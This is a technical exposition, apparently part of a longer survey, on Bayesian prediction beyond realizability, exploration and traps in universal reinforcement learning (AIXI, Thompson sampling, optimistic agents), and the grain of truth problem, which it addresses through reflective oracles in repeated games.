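### An uncountable class that no prior can serve

In both of these failures, log loss stayed low relative to the best hypothesis. A countable class guarantees this because, on any data, the regret against a hypothesis with prior weight w is at most ln(1/w). This guarantee does not hold in general for uncountable classes. In *Things Bayes can't do*, Ryabko (2016) constructed an uncountable class on which every Bayesian mixture has regret that grows linearly with time, although another predictor's average regret goes to zero.

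The alphabet has three symbols, 0, 1 and 2. The construction starts with sequences of 0s and 1s in which the fraction of 1s tends to 1/3 at a certain rate, and assigns an expert to each sequence. As long as the data match its sequence, an expert gives probability 1/3 that the next symbol is 1 and 2/3 that it is 0. After the first mismatch, the expert predicts 2 with certainty forever.

If the data follow one of these sequences, its expert loses 0.92 bits per step. On each of these sequences, the biased coin makes the same forecasts as that sequence's expert, so it has the same loss. To compete with the experts on other data, Ryabko averages the coin with a predictor that gives all three symbols equal probability and with a mixture of sequences that end in 2s forever. The average regret of this combination against every expert goes to zero on data from any source.

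A mixture of the experts does much worse. Suppose the prior picks an expert's sequence by tossing the biased coin, and the latest symbol is a 1. By weight, two thirds of the experts that had matched the data until then have a 0 at that position. All the experts that had matched until then gave the same forecast for the latest symbol, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. Those with a 0 now forecast a 2, so the mixture gives probability 2/3 to a 2, which never appears. After a 0, it gives a 2 probability 1/3.

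No other prior solves the problem. For long strings, the probability that the mixture assigns to the first n symbols is essentially the coin's probability for those symbols times the total prior weight of the experts whose sequences begin with them. There are about 2^(0.92n) typical beginnings, and their weights sum to at most 1, so a typical beginning has a weight of at most about 2^(−0.92n). This adds at least about 0.92 bits per step to the mixture's loss, for a total of at least about 1.84. Over 1,000 steps, the right expert loses about 918 bits and the mixture, on average over the sequences, loses at least about 1,837. Giving all three symbols equal probability would lead to a loss of only 1,585 bits.

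The mixture of deterministic sequences with the same frequency of 1s, described earlier, does achieve a loss of 0.92 bits per step, because its only loss comes from not knowing which sequence is the true one. Here each expert already loses 0.92 bits per step from uncertainty about its own sequence, and the prior adds the same loss again. Ryabko argues that the minimum description length principle and the usual methods for combining expert advice fail in the same way, because they also penalize each expert, while good prediction for this class requires raising the experts' probabilities.

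These experts are artificial, since no one would design a forecaster that predicts 2s forever after one unexpected symbol. More familiar uncountable classes don't have this problem. Ryabko proves that a countable mixture of Markov chains has vanishing average regret against every chain of finite memory, on any data. His proof uses a stricter kind of closeness than the realizable case needs. Two laws are close if their log probabilities per symbol are nearly equal on every long string, including strings that neither law is likely to produce. If a countable subset contains a law close to each member of the class in this sense, that law predicts nearly as well as the member on any data.

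For the class of all stationary laws, no predictor has vanishing average regret, even though a mixture predicts every stationary law when that law generates the data. For each binary sequence t, Ryabko describes a stationary process that repeatedly prints a marker and then the beginning of t. After each symbol it continues with probability 2/3 and otherwise starts again. If the data are t, this process loses about log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 bits per step. A predictor with vanishing regret would have to keep its loss to about that level on every binary sequence, but every predictor loses at least one bit per step on some of them.

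### When some member predicts well

Ryabko (2010), in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases*, studies a case between assuming that the class contains the truth and assuming nothing. Ryabko assumes that at least one member of the class has a vanishing average loss on the true data, and asks for a predictor whose average loss also vanishes. Similarly, someone who models a process as a Markov chain often believes that some chain may predict it well even if the process is not a Markov chain.

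The doubling runs fit this assumption if the class contains a predictor that, after t flips, assigns probability t/(t+1) to the next flip repeating the last. Over n flips, the repeats together add at most log₂(n+1) bits to its loss, and each change of symbol adds at most log₂(n+1) bits. There are only about log₂ n changes, so its average loss goes to zero, as does that of any mixture that gives it positive weight.

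For uncountable classes, Ryabko proves that if any predictor solves the intermediate problem, some mixture of countably many members of the class also solves it. His counterexample doesn't contradict this, since even the right expert loses 0.92 bits per step on its own sequence. The theorem gives no finite-time bound, unlike his corresponding result for the realizable case.

Assuming that some member of the class predicts the data well also doesn't guarantee that a solution exists, meaning a single predictor that does well on all such data. Ryabko takes the stationary process that restarts and modifies it so that it becomes less likely to restart the further it gets into t, which can be any binary sequence. Its total loss on the first n steps of t is then at most about 2 log₂ n + 1 bits, or 21 bits after 1,000 steps. Every binary sequence therefore has a stationary law that predicts it with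 vanishing average loss, so a solution for the class of stationary laws would have to predict every binary sequence, which no single predictor can do. When a class is very large, the assumption that some member predicts the data well is weak, because it may not rule out any sequence.

### Enlarging the class

Ryabko concludes that it is better to choose a class large enough to contain the truth, even if the best achievable average loss is then positive. In his counterexample, if we add the deterministic sequences to the class of experts, a prior over them can reproduce the biased coin, and the loss falls from 1.84 to 0.92 bits per step.

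Enlarging the class weakens the guarantee. The class of all binary sequences contains any binary data, but no predictor can guarantee a loss below one bit per step on every sequence in it. This limit comes from the hardest sequences in the class, and enlarging the class need not make predictions much worse on the others. If we give the old mixture half the weight and spread the other half over the new hypotheses, the enlarged mixture loses at most one bit more in total than the old one on any data. Averaged over more and more steps, that extra bit goes to zero, so enlarging the class this way never makes the long-run average log loss worse.

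For other goals, enlarging the class can do harm. Adding the 0.25 coin stopped a prior from learning the fair coin, and the infinitely many bad classifiers misled the learner in Grünwald and Langford's example. A designer who needs the posterior to identify a hypothesis, or who judges predictions by something other than log loss, has to check after every addition that the enlarged class still meets that goal.

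Ryabko's advice is also hard to follow because a learner that runs on a real computer can't evaluate detailed hypotheses about a world far more complex than itself. Such a learner can still compete with the hypotheses it can evaluate. It could also use credal sets, which describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified, so a hypothesis can be true without being a complete law.

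## What an acting agent needs beyond realizability

A predictor learns to forecast if its prior gives the true law positive weight, but an agent whose prior gives the true environment positive weight can still act badly forever, because it sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

Suppose an agent has a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step and an untried action that permanently changes its situation. The untried action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step in one possible environment and 0 in the other. The prior gives these environments weights of 0.01 and 0.99, so the agent expects 0.01 per step from the untried action and chooses the safe one. The safe action gives the same reward in both environments, so the weights don't change and the agent keeps choosing it. If the first environment is the true one, the agent predicts perfectly along its own path, with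 zero log loss, but gets half the reward it could have.

A more patient agent makes the same choice, because the untried action is worth 0.01 per step however much the agent values the future. The choice could change if the agent could return to the safe action after one bad step. With a discount factor γ, a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as a reward now. Trying the action would then be worth 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5γ, which exceeds 0.5 when γ is above about 0.99.

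### Learning the value of one's own policy

A *policy* π gives the probability of each action after each history. A policy and an environment μ determine a probability distribution over sequences of actions and percepts. The policy contributes the same factors to a history's probability under μ and under the mixture. So if the mixture dominates μ, the results about dominance also apply to the history that the agent's own policy produces.

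The *value* of a policy after a given history is the expected discounted sum of its future rewards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a countable class with positive weights, Leike proves *on-policy value convergence*: if the agent follows a policy π, the value of π under the mixture converges with probability 1 to its value in the true environment. The two values differ by at most the total variation distance between the mixture's distribution over futures and the true one, and this distance goes to zero by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. The result doesn't cover actions the agent never takes. In the example, the agent correctly values its own policy at 0.5 from the start but never corrects its estimate of 0.01 for the alternative.

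On an uncountable class, the true environment usually has weight zero and strong merging can fail. But an agent that discounts the future may not need forecasts of the whole future. Its *effective horizon* is the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is 459 steps, no matter when we start counting. Leike's general theorem applies to any predictor and has three cases:

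- If the predictor merges strongly with the true law under π, the values converge under any discounting.
- If it merges only weakly, the values still converge if the effective horizon stays bounded.
- If it merges almost weakly and the horizon stays bounded, the average error in value over time goes to zero.

Slot machines with unknown payout rates illustrate the second case. If an agent puts an independent uniform prior on each rate, its class is uncountable and every environment in it has weight zero. Its forecasts for any machine it plays infinitely often converge to that machine's true rate. Errors about the other machines stop mattering once it no longer plays them. The agent therefore merges weakly with the truth under any policy, and with a fixed γ it learns the value of the policy it follows.

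Weak merging is not enough when the horizon keeps growing. Suppose the reward at step t has discount weight 1/t², so the effective horizon for ε = 0.01 is about 99t. The observations are flips of a fair coin, and the reward at step t is 1 if the number of heads so far is within √t of t/2, and 0 otherwise. An agent that uses Laplace's rule can't yet rule out a slightly biased coin, which would push the count out of this range well within the agent's horizon. Whenever exactly half of a long run of flips have been heads, the true value is about 0.99, but the agent's estimate is about 0.84. More data doesn't shrink this gap, because the horizon grows with the data.

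### What a prior can do to AIXI

The slot-machine agent and the agent in the opening example both learn the value of their own policies. Laurent Orseau showed that learning this value can make a Bayesian agent stop exploring. He proved that in any countable class that contains all computable environments, no Bayes-optimal policy learns to act optimally in every environment.

Leike's version of the proof uses a deterministic environment μ in which staying at home gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The agent can also go on an excursion, which gives no reward and at step t lasts long enough to use up all but a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight. If the agent went on infinitely many excursions, the true value of its policy at the start of each would be at most 1/t, so by on-policy convergence its estimates at those times would go to zero. But μ is deterministic and the agent's observations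 never contradict it, so the posterior weight of μ never falls below its prior weight w. Since staying at home in μ has value 0.5, the agent can always expect at least w/2 from the best policy. This contradicts the estimates going to zero, so the agent eventually stops exploring.

Consider an environment that matches μ until after the last excursion, but where leaving home after that leads to a reward of 1 at every step. This environment is computable and has positive prior weight, but the agent never leaves home again and loses 0.5 per step forever.

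Leike and Hutter found in 2015 that an unfortunate prior can do much more damage. Their construction works for any computable deterministic policy π, such as one that always does nothing. For each environment in AIXI's class, we define a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. We then move 99 percent of each environment's prior weight to its twin. The agent can't distinguish an environment from its twin while it follows π, so it always expects at most 0.01 from deviating. It follows π for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike calls such a prior *dogmatic*.

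Every environment still has positive weight under this prior. The new mixture gives any history at least 0.01 times the probability the old one gave it, so its log loss is at most 4.6 nats higher on any data, and the forecasts don't change while the agent follows π. A change in the prior that barely worsens prediction can therefore determine everything the agent does.

AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This does not favour AIXI over other policies, because Leike proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in a class that contains all computable environments. If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must act differently after some history, and some computable environment reproduces that history and then permanently rewards the action that π favours.

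### Asymptotic optimality and traps

A more demanding goal, *asymptotic optimality*, requires that in every environment of the class, the gap between the best possible value and the value of the agent's policy goes to zero along the agent's own history. The convergence can be with probability 1, in expectation, or only on average over time. Because an environment can change after any amount of experience, an asymptotically optimal agent for a general class has to keep exploring forever, for a whole effective horizon each time.

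Bayes-optimal agents can meet this goal in narrower classes. A *Markov decision process* is an environment in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and the agent observes the state. It is *ergodic* if every policy keeps returning to every state. Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal for ergodic processes with finitely many states if the effective horizon grows without limit. Relearning the whole environment then takes a share of the horizon that shrinks to zero. According to Leike, the result fails when the horizon is bounded, because a dogmatic prior can again prevent exploration.

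In the opening example, an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually try the untried action, since it might be in the good environment. The two environments look the same until then, so it also tries the action in the bad one and earns nothing afterwards. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, because every action in the trap is worth 0 and so whatever it does there is optimal. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues conclude in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that in general an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

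I would be wrong to call the cautious agent's choice a mistake by its own prior, which gives the trap a probability of 0.99.

Anyone who designs an agent for an environment with traps must therefore decide whether avoiding them matters more than eventually finding the best policy.

### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed for slot-machine problems in 1933, makes a Bayesian agent explore. In the version Leike and his coauthors study, the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. In the opening example, each draw has a 1 percent chance of picking the good environment. If the agent follows each policy for 459 steps, it first takes the untried action after about 45,000 steps on average.

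Leike and colleagues report that, under any discounting, the expected gap between the best value and the value of Thompson sampling goes to zero for every environment in a countable class with positive prior weights. Informally, if the agent draws an environment whose best value is higher than the true environment's, the rewards fall short of its predictions and it loses weight. An environment whose best value is too low may keep its weight while the agent follows its policy, but the agent also keeps drawing the true environment, whose policy earns more than the pessimistic environment predicts.

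The full proof, in Leike's thesis, depends on countability. It uses a finite set of environments that holds nearly all of the posterior weight, and each environment's weight in that set stays above a fixed positive number. Under a continuous prior, the agent draws the exact true environment with probability zero, so a proof has to show that the optimal policies of nearby environments also do well in the true one.

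Exploring in this way can lose a lot of reward. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.999, exactly one of 1,000 others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent that considers each of the 1,000 equally likely to be the best plays the first machine throughout and earns about 1 unit less than someone who knows the best machine. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines on average before it finds the best one, and earns about 500 units less.

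This loss is the agent's *regret*, the total reward it forgoes compared with the best policy for the true environment. If there are traps, regret can't always grow more slowly than time. Leike and colleagues therefore assume *recoverability*. Roughly, an agent that behaves as badly as possible and then switches to the optimal policy must expect nearly the same value from then on as one that followed that policy all along, and the difference must go to zero as the switch comes later. They prove that in a recoverable environment, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in expectation has an average regret per step that goes to zero, though they give no rate. The theorem also requires that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

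A fixed discount factor meets the conditions on discounting but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Suppose a mistake leaves the agent without reward for 100 steps, after which it again receives 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the mistake reduces the value by 63 percent whenever it happens. With discount weights e^(−√t)/√t, whose horizon grows roughly like √t, it reduces the value by 39 percent at step 10,000 and 5 percent at step 1,000,000. Under a growing horizon, every environment with finitely many states is recoverable if the agent can always get from any state to any other, even if it can't observe the state directly.

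### Optimistic agents

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that explore by acting on the most favourable hypothesis. Given a finite class of deterministic environments, the agent picks the one with the highest attainable value among those that fit its history. It follows that environment's optimal policy until an observation contradicts the environment, and then picks again.

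Only finitely many contradictions can occur, so the agent eventually keeps one hypothesis forever. From then on, it receives exactly the rewards that this hypothesis predicts. The true environment was also among the candidates, so these rewards are worth at least as much as those the best policy would receive in the true environment. The agent therefore eventually acts optimally, even if its hypothesis is false.

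With N environments, the agent's value falls short of the optimal value by more than a fraction δ of the maximum on at most (N − 1) ln(1/δ)/(1 − γ) steps. For ten environments, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is about 4,100 steps. The bound grows linearly with N, which is unavoidable in general. The bound can be much smaller if the environments are combinations of a few *laws*, each of which predicts part of what happens, because one observation can then rule out many environments. The improved bound is proportional to the number of laws. For example, if each of twenty features follows one of two laws of its own, there are about a million environments but only 40 laws.

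For finite classes of stochastic environments, the agent discards hypotheses that have become implausible, and the guarantee is only asymptotic. For countable classes, it starts with a finite set and keeps adding hypotheses, and the error bounds depend on how quickly it adds them.

An optimistic agent tries the untried action in the opening example immediately, whatever its prior. Sunehag and Hutter suggest that an agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster in at least one environment in its class, and then be optimistic about the rest. In the example, this rule would leave only the safe action. But if two actions each lead to disaster in a different environment, the rule excludes both and gives no guidance.

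Optimism can also make AIXI itself asymptotically optimal. Sunehag and Hutter prove that this happens in μ if AIXI's mixture dominates μ and, from some time on, the best value under the mixture is at least the best value in μ. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's value in μ approaches the best value under the mixture, and so is eventually at least about as high as the best value in μ. The proof uses dominance only for this convergence. With a fixed discount factor, weak merging can replace dominance, so the argument also works for uncountable classes. The optimism condition is much harder to guarantee. In the opening example, it fails when the good environment is the true one, because the best value is 0.5 under the mixture and 1 in the true environment.

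### From finite classes to countable ones

A class of environments is *learnable* if we can choose a policy for each discount factor γ so that, in every environment of the class, the gap between the policy's initial value and the best possible value goes to zero as γ goes to 1. If every finite subset of a countable class is learnable, so is the whole class.

To prove this, we list the environments as e₁, e₂, e₃, …. For each n, some policies learn the first n environments, so their gap is below 1/n in all n of them once γ is close enough to 1. For each γ, we use the policy for the largest n whose gap is below 1/n at that γ. If there is no largest, we choose one such n for each γ so that n grows without limit as γ goes to 1. In both cases n grows without limit. Whenever n is at least k, the gap in eₖ is below 1/n, so it goes to 0 as γ goes to 1.

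The argument fails for uncountable classes. Suppose each environment is an infinite binary sequence, and the agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly. Any finite set of sequences is learnable, because an agent that guesses the more probable bit under an equal mixture makes a bounded number of errors. But if fair coin flips choose the sequence, every policy has an expected value of 0.5, while an agent that knows the sequence gets 1. The average gap over all sequences is therefore 0.5 for every γ. If the gap went to zero on each sequence, the average would also go to zero, so the class of all sequences is not learnable.

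The proof for countable classes can be extended to show that some uncountable classes are learnable. Suppose a class is a union of subclasses C₁, C₂, C₃, …, and for every n some policies learn the first n subclasses together *uniformly*, meaning that one bound on the gap holds for all their members and goes to zero. We can then choose n for each γ as before, so the whole union is learnable. Learning each subclass separately isn't enough. For example, if choosing action A first brings reward forever and choosing B first brings punishment forever in one environment, and the reverse is true in another, each environment is learnable alone, but no policy does well in both.

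### Environments with continuous parameters

Markov decision processes with a fixed number of states form an uncountable class, because their transition probabilities can be any real numbers between 0 and 1. Leike reports a bound by Peter Auer and colleagues for ergodic processes with S states and A actions. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the regret after t steps is at most about dS√(At). Here d is the *diameter*, the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another. For ten states, two actions and a diameter of 20, the bound without those factors is about 0.03 per step after a hundred million steps. The bound is the same for all processes with the same S, A and d, so by the argument about unions, all ergodic processes with ten states and two actions are learnable together, whatever their diameters.

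These results don't require the true process to have positive prior weight, but they do require a method that explores. A Bayes-optimal agent can fail even in a simple continuous class. Suppose one slot machine is known to pay 0.5 per play and another pays 1 with an unknown probability. The agent has a uniform prior on that probability and γ = 0.99. If the second machine pays nothing on its first four plays, the agent's estimate of its payout rate falls to 1/6. The chance that it is better than the first machine is then too small to justify another play, so the agent abandons it for good. If the true rate is 0.6, this happens with probability at least 2.6 percent, and the agent then loses 0.1 per step forever.

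Thompson sampling keeps trying the second machine, though less and less often if it is worse. It draws a payout rate for the machine from the posterior and plays the machine whenever the draw exceeds 0.5. Leike notes that Thompson sampling attains optimal regret in such slot-machine problems. That result doesn't extend to every continuous family. Leike and colleagues describe problems in which each action's expected reward is a linear function of unknown parameters, and the most efficient way to learn involves actions already known to be inferior. Thompson sampling rarely takes such actions, and optimistic agents avoid them.

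Thompson sampling in Markov decision processes also has regret bounds, which Leike and colleagues credit to Ian Osband, Benjamin Van Roy, Aditya Gopalan, Shie Mannor and others. Some are Bayesian, meaning they limit regret averaged over environments drawn from the agent's prior. If that average is 0.001 per step, environments with regret above 0.1 per step have a total prior weight of at most 1 percent. Under a continuous prior, each environment has weight zero, so any particular one could be among these high-regret environments. A proof about one fixed environment therefore needs a frequentist bound, which holds for each environment separately.

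## When the world contains the agent or others like it

Enlarging a hypothesis class doesn't always make it include the true law. If something in the environment can work out what the agent predicts and react to it, the true law depends on the agent's class and prior and can lie outside the class however many hypotheses the agent adds.

### An environment that does the opposite

Suppose an agent guesses one bit at each step and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. It forecasts with a mixture ξ that gives every hypothesis in some class positive weight. An environment ν computes the agent's forecast from the history and outputs the less probable bit, breaking ties against the agent, as in the sequences built earlier to defeat a predictor. The agent's reward is always 0, and its log loss is at least one bit per step.

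The mixture ξ gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, so its total log loss is at least n bits. If ν had any positive weight, dominance would put a fixed limit on that loss, so ν can't be in the class. The weaker versions of realizability fail too, because the same bound implies that ν is not absolutely continuous with respect to ξ and that the average loss never falls below one bit per prediction.

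Adding ν to the class produces a new mixture, which a new environment can contradict in the same way. Limiting the computing power of the hypotheses doesn't help either. If the class contains all programs that take at most a million steps per symbol, computing the mixture takes far longer than a million steps, so an environment that computes it is too slow to belong to the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

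AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable environment, but AIXI itself is incomputable, so a world that contains a second AIXI need not match any hypothesis in the class. The first AIXI then has no guarantee of good forecasts, although its forecasts may still be good. For example, if the second AIXI always takes the same action, a very short program describes its behaviour, and the first AIXI soon predicts it.

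### Players who learn about each other

Game theorists met the same difficulty in repeated games. Two players choose actions at the same time, see each other's actions, collect their payoffs and play again. To each player, the other's strategy is the unknown environment. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies.

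In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer proved that players can reach such an equilibrium by Bayesian learning alone. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with a prior over the other players' strategies and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. The theorem requires the true law of play to be absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs, which holds if each prior gives the others' actual strategies positive weight. Then, for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a time after which play proceeds almost exactly as in some ε-Nash equilibrium. The proof uses merging to show that each player eventually best responds to nearly correct forecasts of play.

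The conclusion is about the course of play, and the players' strategies may not be best responses to each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Each player would start cooperating as soon as the other did, but each assigns only a 1 percent probability to the other having this strategy and otherwise expects the other to defect forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected gain from cooperating once to find out is smaller than the payoff lost in that round, so both defect forever. The play matches the equilibrium in which both always defect, yet each player could do better against the other's actual strategy.

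Players' long-run behavior also depends on how patient they are. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) notes that players who care only about the current round converge to an equilibrium of the single-round game, and describes games in which extremely patient players don't settle on repeating such an equilibrium.

### The grain of truth problem

The theorem assumes that each prior covers strategies that are themselves best responses to priors. The class of all strategies includes them, but it is uncountable. Even the strategies that ignore the opponent include every infinite sequence of actions, and no predictor learns all of those. We therefore want a countable class that contains the best responses to priors over that same class. Finding a reasonably large one is the *grain of truth problem*.

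Some small classes of strategies contain a best response to every prior over the class. In the prisoner's dilemma, let strategy t cooperate until step t or until the opponent defects, and defect forever afterwards. The class contains strategy t for every t, along with the strategy that defects only after the opponent has. Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to defect as well. Before that, a player only has to decide when to defect first, if ever, and the class contains a strategy for each choice. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein point out that adding tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last action, destroys this property. A player who might be facing tit-for-tat may want to cooperate again after defecting, in a pattern that no strategy in the class follows.

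*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why trying to repair a class by adding the missing best responses is circular. Expanding the set of strategies that player 2 considers possible to include player 1's best response changes player 2's mixture, which may change player 2's best response. Including that new response in player 1's class then changes player 1's mixture, and so on. A solution has to be a fixed point of this process.

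### What can't be achieved

Matching pennies shows why a fixed point is hard to find. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose both players act deterministically and both learn to predict each other. From some round on, each is almost certain of the other's next move and chooses the winning reply, so both would win every round, which is impossible.

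John Nachbar turned this conflict into a general theorem in papers of 1997 and 2005. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state it as the incompatibility of four conditions on a class of strategies, for games such as matching pennies:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The class still contains a strategy after simple changes to it, such as swapping the names of the actions.
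- For every randomizing strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class always picks an action to which the randomizing one gives at least a fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The conflict appears in matching pennies. Suppose player 1 uses a nearly best response and the fixed probability is 10 percent. The third condition implies that the class contains a deterministic strategy d that always picks an action player 1 takes with probability at least 10 percent. The second implies that the class also contains the strategy for player 2 that always shows the opposite of d. Player 1 learns to predict this opponent and could then win every round. But player 1 still shows the same side as d at least 10 percent of the time and loses those rounds, so its strategy isn't a nearly best response.

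Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, obtained a different impossibility result for players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs. Suppose nature adds a small random number from a continuous distribution to each payoff in matching pennies. A rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same expected value, and with probability 1 they don't, so the players act deterministically. We have seen that two deterministic players can't both learn to predict each other and respond optimally. Foster and Young describe a feedback loop in which a player's attempt to predict the opponent changes what the opponent does next. They conclude that in such games the forecasts stay substantially wrong for a positive fraction of the time under any learning rule.

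### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around these obstacles in 2015. A *reflective oracle* is a device that answers questions about machines that can flip coins and can consult the same device. A question names a machine T, an input x and a threshold p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The answers follow two rules:

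- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is no.

In all other cases either answer is allowed, and the oracle may choose between them at random.

The hardest case seems to be a machine built to contradict the oracle. Machine L, which has access to its own program, queries the oracle on whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. L outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, L always outputs 0, so the oracle should have answered no. If the oracle always answers no, L always outputs 1, so it should have answered yes.

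If the oracle answers yes with probability q, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below ½, L outputs 1 more than half the time, so the rules require q = 1. If q is above ½, they require q = 0. The only consistent value is q = ½. L then outputs 1 with probability ½, which equals the threshold, so neither rule applies and the oracle may randomize. For a machine built the same way with a threshold of 0.3, the oracle has to answer yes with probability 0.7.

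Fallenstein and coauthors used a fixed-point argument to prove that some oracle satisfies the rules for all machines. Its answers also complete each machine's output probabilities so that they sum to 1. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5. In the definition Wyeth and colleagues use, the answer switches at a single point between the two, such as 0.42. That point can serve as the machine's completed probability of outputting 1. Anyone with access to the oracle can find it by repeatedly halving the interval, and ten questions locate it to within about 0.001.

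This solves the listing problem that arose for computable laws. We can list all machines, including faulty ones, and the oracle completes each of them. The resulting class is countable and contains every computable law.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Consider the class of all strategies that such machines can carry out. If a player has a prior over the other players' strategies in this class, the player's best response is also in the class. The proof constructs a machine that carries it out.

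The machine must first estimate the mixture, which is the prior-weighted average of the listed strategies. It can do this to any accuracy if a program can calculate the prior weights and they sum to 1. Solomonoff's weights sum to less than 1, and a program can approximate them only from below. For these weights, Wyeth and colleagues construct a machine that queries the oracle about its own earlier forecasts, and they prove that its completed law dominates every strategy in the class.

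Next, the machine estimates the value of each action. Rewards are bounded and the player discounts the future, so rewards far ahead barely matter and the machine can estimate each value as precisely as required. But if two actions have exactly the same value, no amount of precision will establish that they do, and a machine that waited for a winner could wait forever. The oracle solves this problem. Let V(a) and V(b) be the values of two actions, between 0 and 1. We build another machine that outputs 1 with probability

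½ [V(a) − V(b) + 1],

and ask the oracle whether this exceeds one half. With values of 0.7 and 0.5 the probability is 0.6, so the answer is yes and the player chooses a. If b is better, the answer is no. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, which does no harm because both actions are optimal.

The environment that contradicts the agent's forecasts belongs to the class of environments that oracle machines can produce, because a machine can query the oracle on whether the mixture's probability for a 1 exceeds one half, then output 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. This environment has some positive weight w in a mixture over that class. Whenever the forecast differs from one half, the environment produces the less probable bit with certainty and the mixture loses more than one bit. Since the total expected loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits, this happens fewer than log₂(1/w) times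 on average. At every other step, the forecast is exactly one half and the environment's bit depends on the oracle's random answer. The probability of that bit being 1 also has to approach one half for the total loss to stay finite, so the environment approaches a fair coin, for which one half is the best possible forecast.

Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because the class violates his third condition. One strategy in the class queries the oracle at step t for the action the t-th machine on the list would take, then takes the opposite action. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere on the list, so at the corresponding step it takes an action to which the opposing strategy assigns probability zero.

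Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either, because the class is countable and can't accommodate payoffs that are arbitrary real numbers. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can adjust the mixture through how it completes faulty machines, which can make two actions exactly equal in value. This way of avoiding the result is less satisfying, because an exact tie disappears after the smallest change to a payoff, whereas computable values can approximate a coin's uncomputable bias well enough. The restriction to countably many payoffs is therefore essential here.

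### What converges

In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with priors of this kind meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, so their play comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies with a discount factor near zero, they end up showing heads and tails with nearly equal probability, even though they are not instructed to randomize. A Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, but that response need not belong to the strategy class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein suggested in 2016 that reflective oracles could satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, and Wyeth and colleagues supplied the strategy class and the proof.

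The players may also not know the game, or even that other players exist. Each player has a prior over all environments that oracle machines can produce, and these include the true environment, which contains the other players. A grain of truth is not enough, because a Bayes-optimal player may never explore. The 2016 paper therefore uses Thompson sampling, whose policies also belong to the class if the prior weights sum to 1 and can be estimated with the oracle. For every ε, the probability that a player's policy is within ε of a best response to the others' actual policies goes to 1. This is a stronger result about the policies than Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, although a player who has fallen into a trap also satisfies it.

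Both results hold for *limit-computable* strategies, because some reflective oracle is limit computable. To approximate one, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein search through partial oracles. At stage k, a partial oracle answers the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. A program runs each machine in those questions for k steps and checks whether the answers already violate a rule. If they don't, it looks for an extension to stage k + 1, and if no extension works, it goes back and tries another partial oracle. Each stage has only finitely many partial oracles, and since a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of extensions can continue forever.

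We can stop the program at any time and get a preliminary answer, but we never learn how accurate that answer is, as with Solomonoff's forecasts. Limit computability also means that a reflective oracle can't decide which programs halt, because randomizing the answers removes the information needed to do so.

### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world. But a physical agent is part of the world, so its actions follow the same laws as everything else. An obvious way to represent this is to apply Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Researchers had generally assumed that the resulting agent fails. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this agent *joint AIXI* and examine that assumption in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

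In one example environment, each percept repeats the preceding action. For AIXI, this is a simple hypothesis with positive weight. Joint AIXI's hypotheses must also predict the actions, and how well they do so affects their weights. If the actions follow a certain incomputable sequence, the whole history lies outside the class, and joint AIXI's probability for the correct percept doesn't converge to 1.

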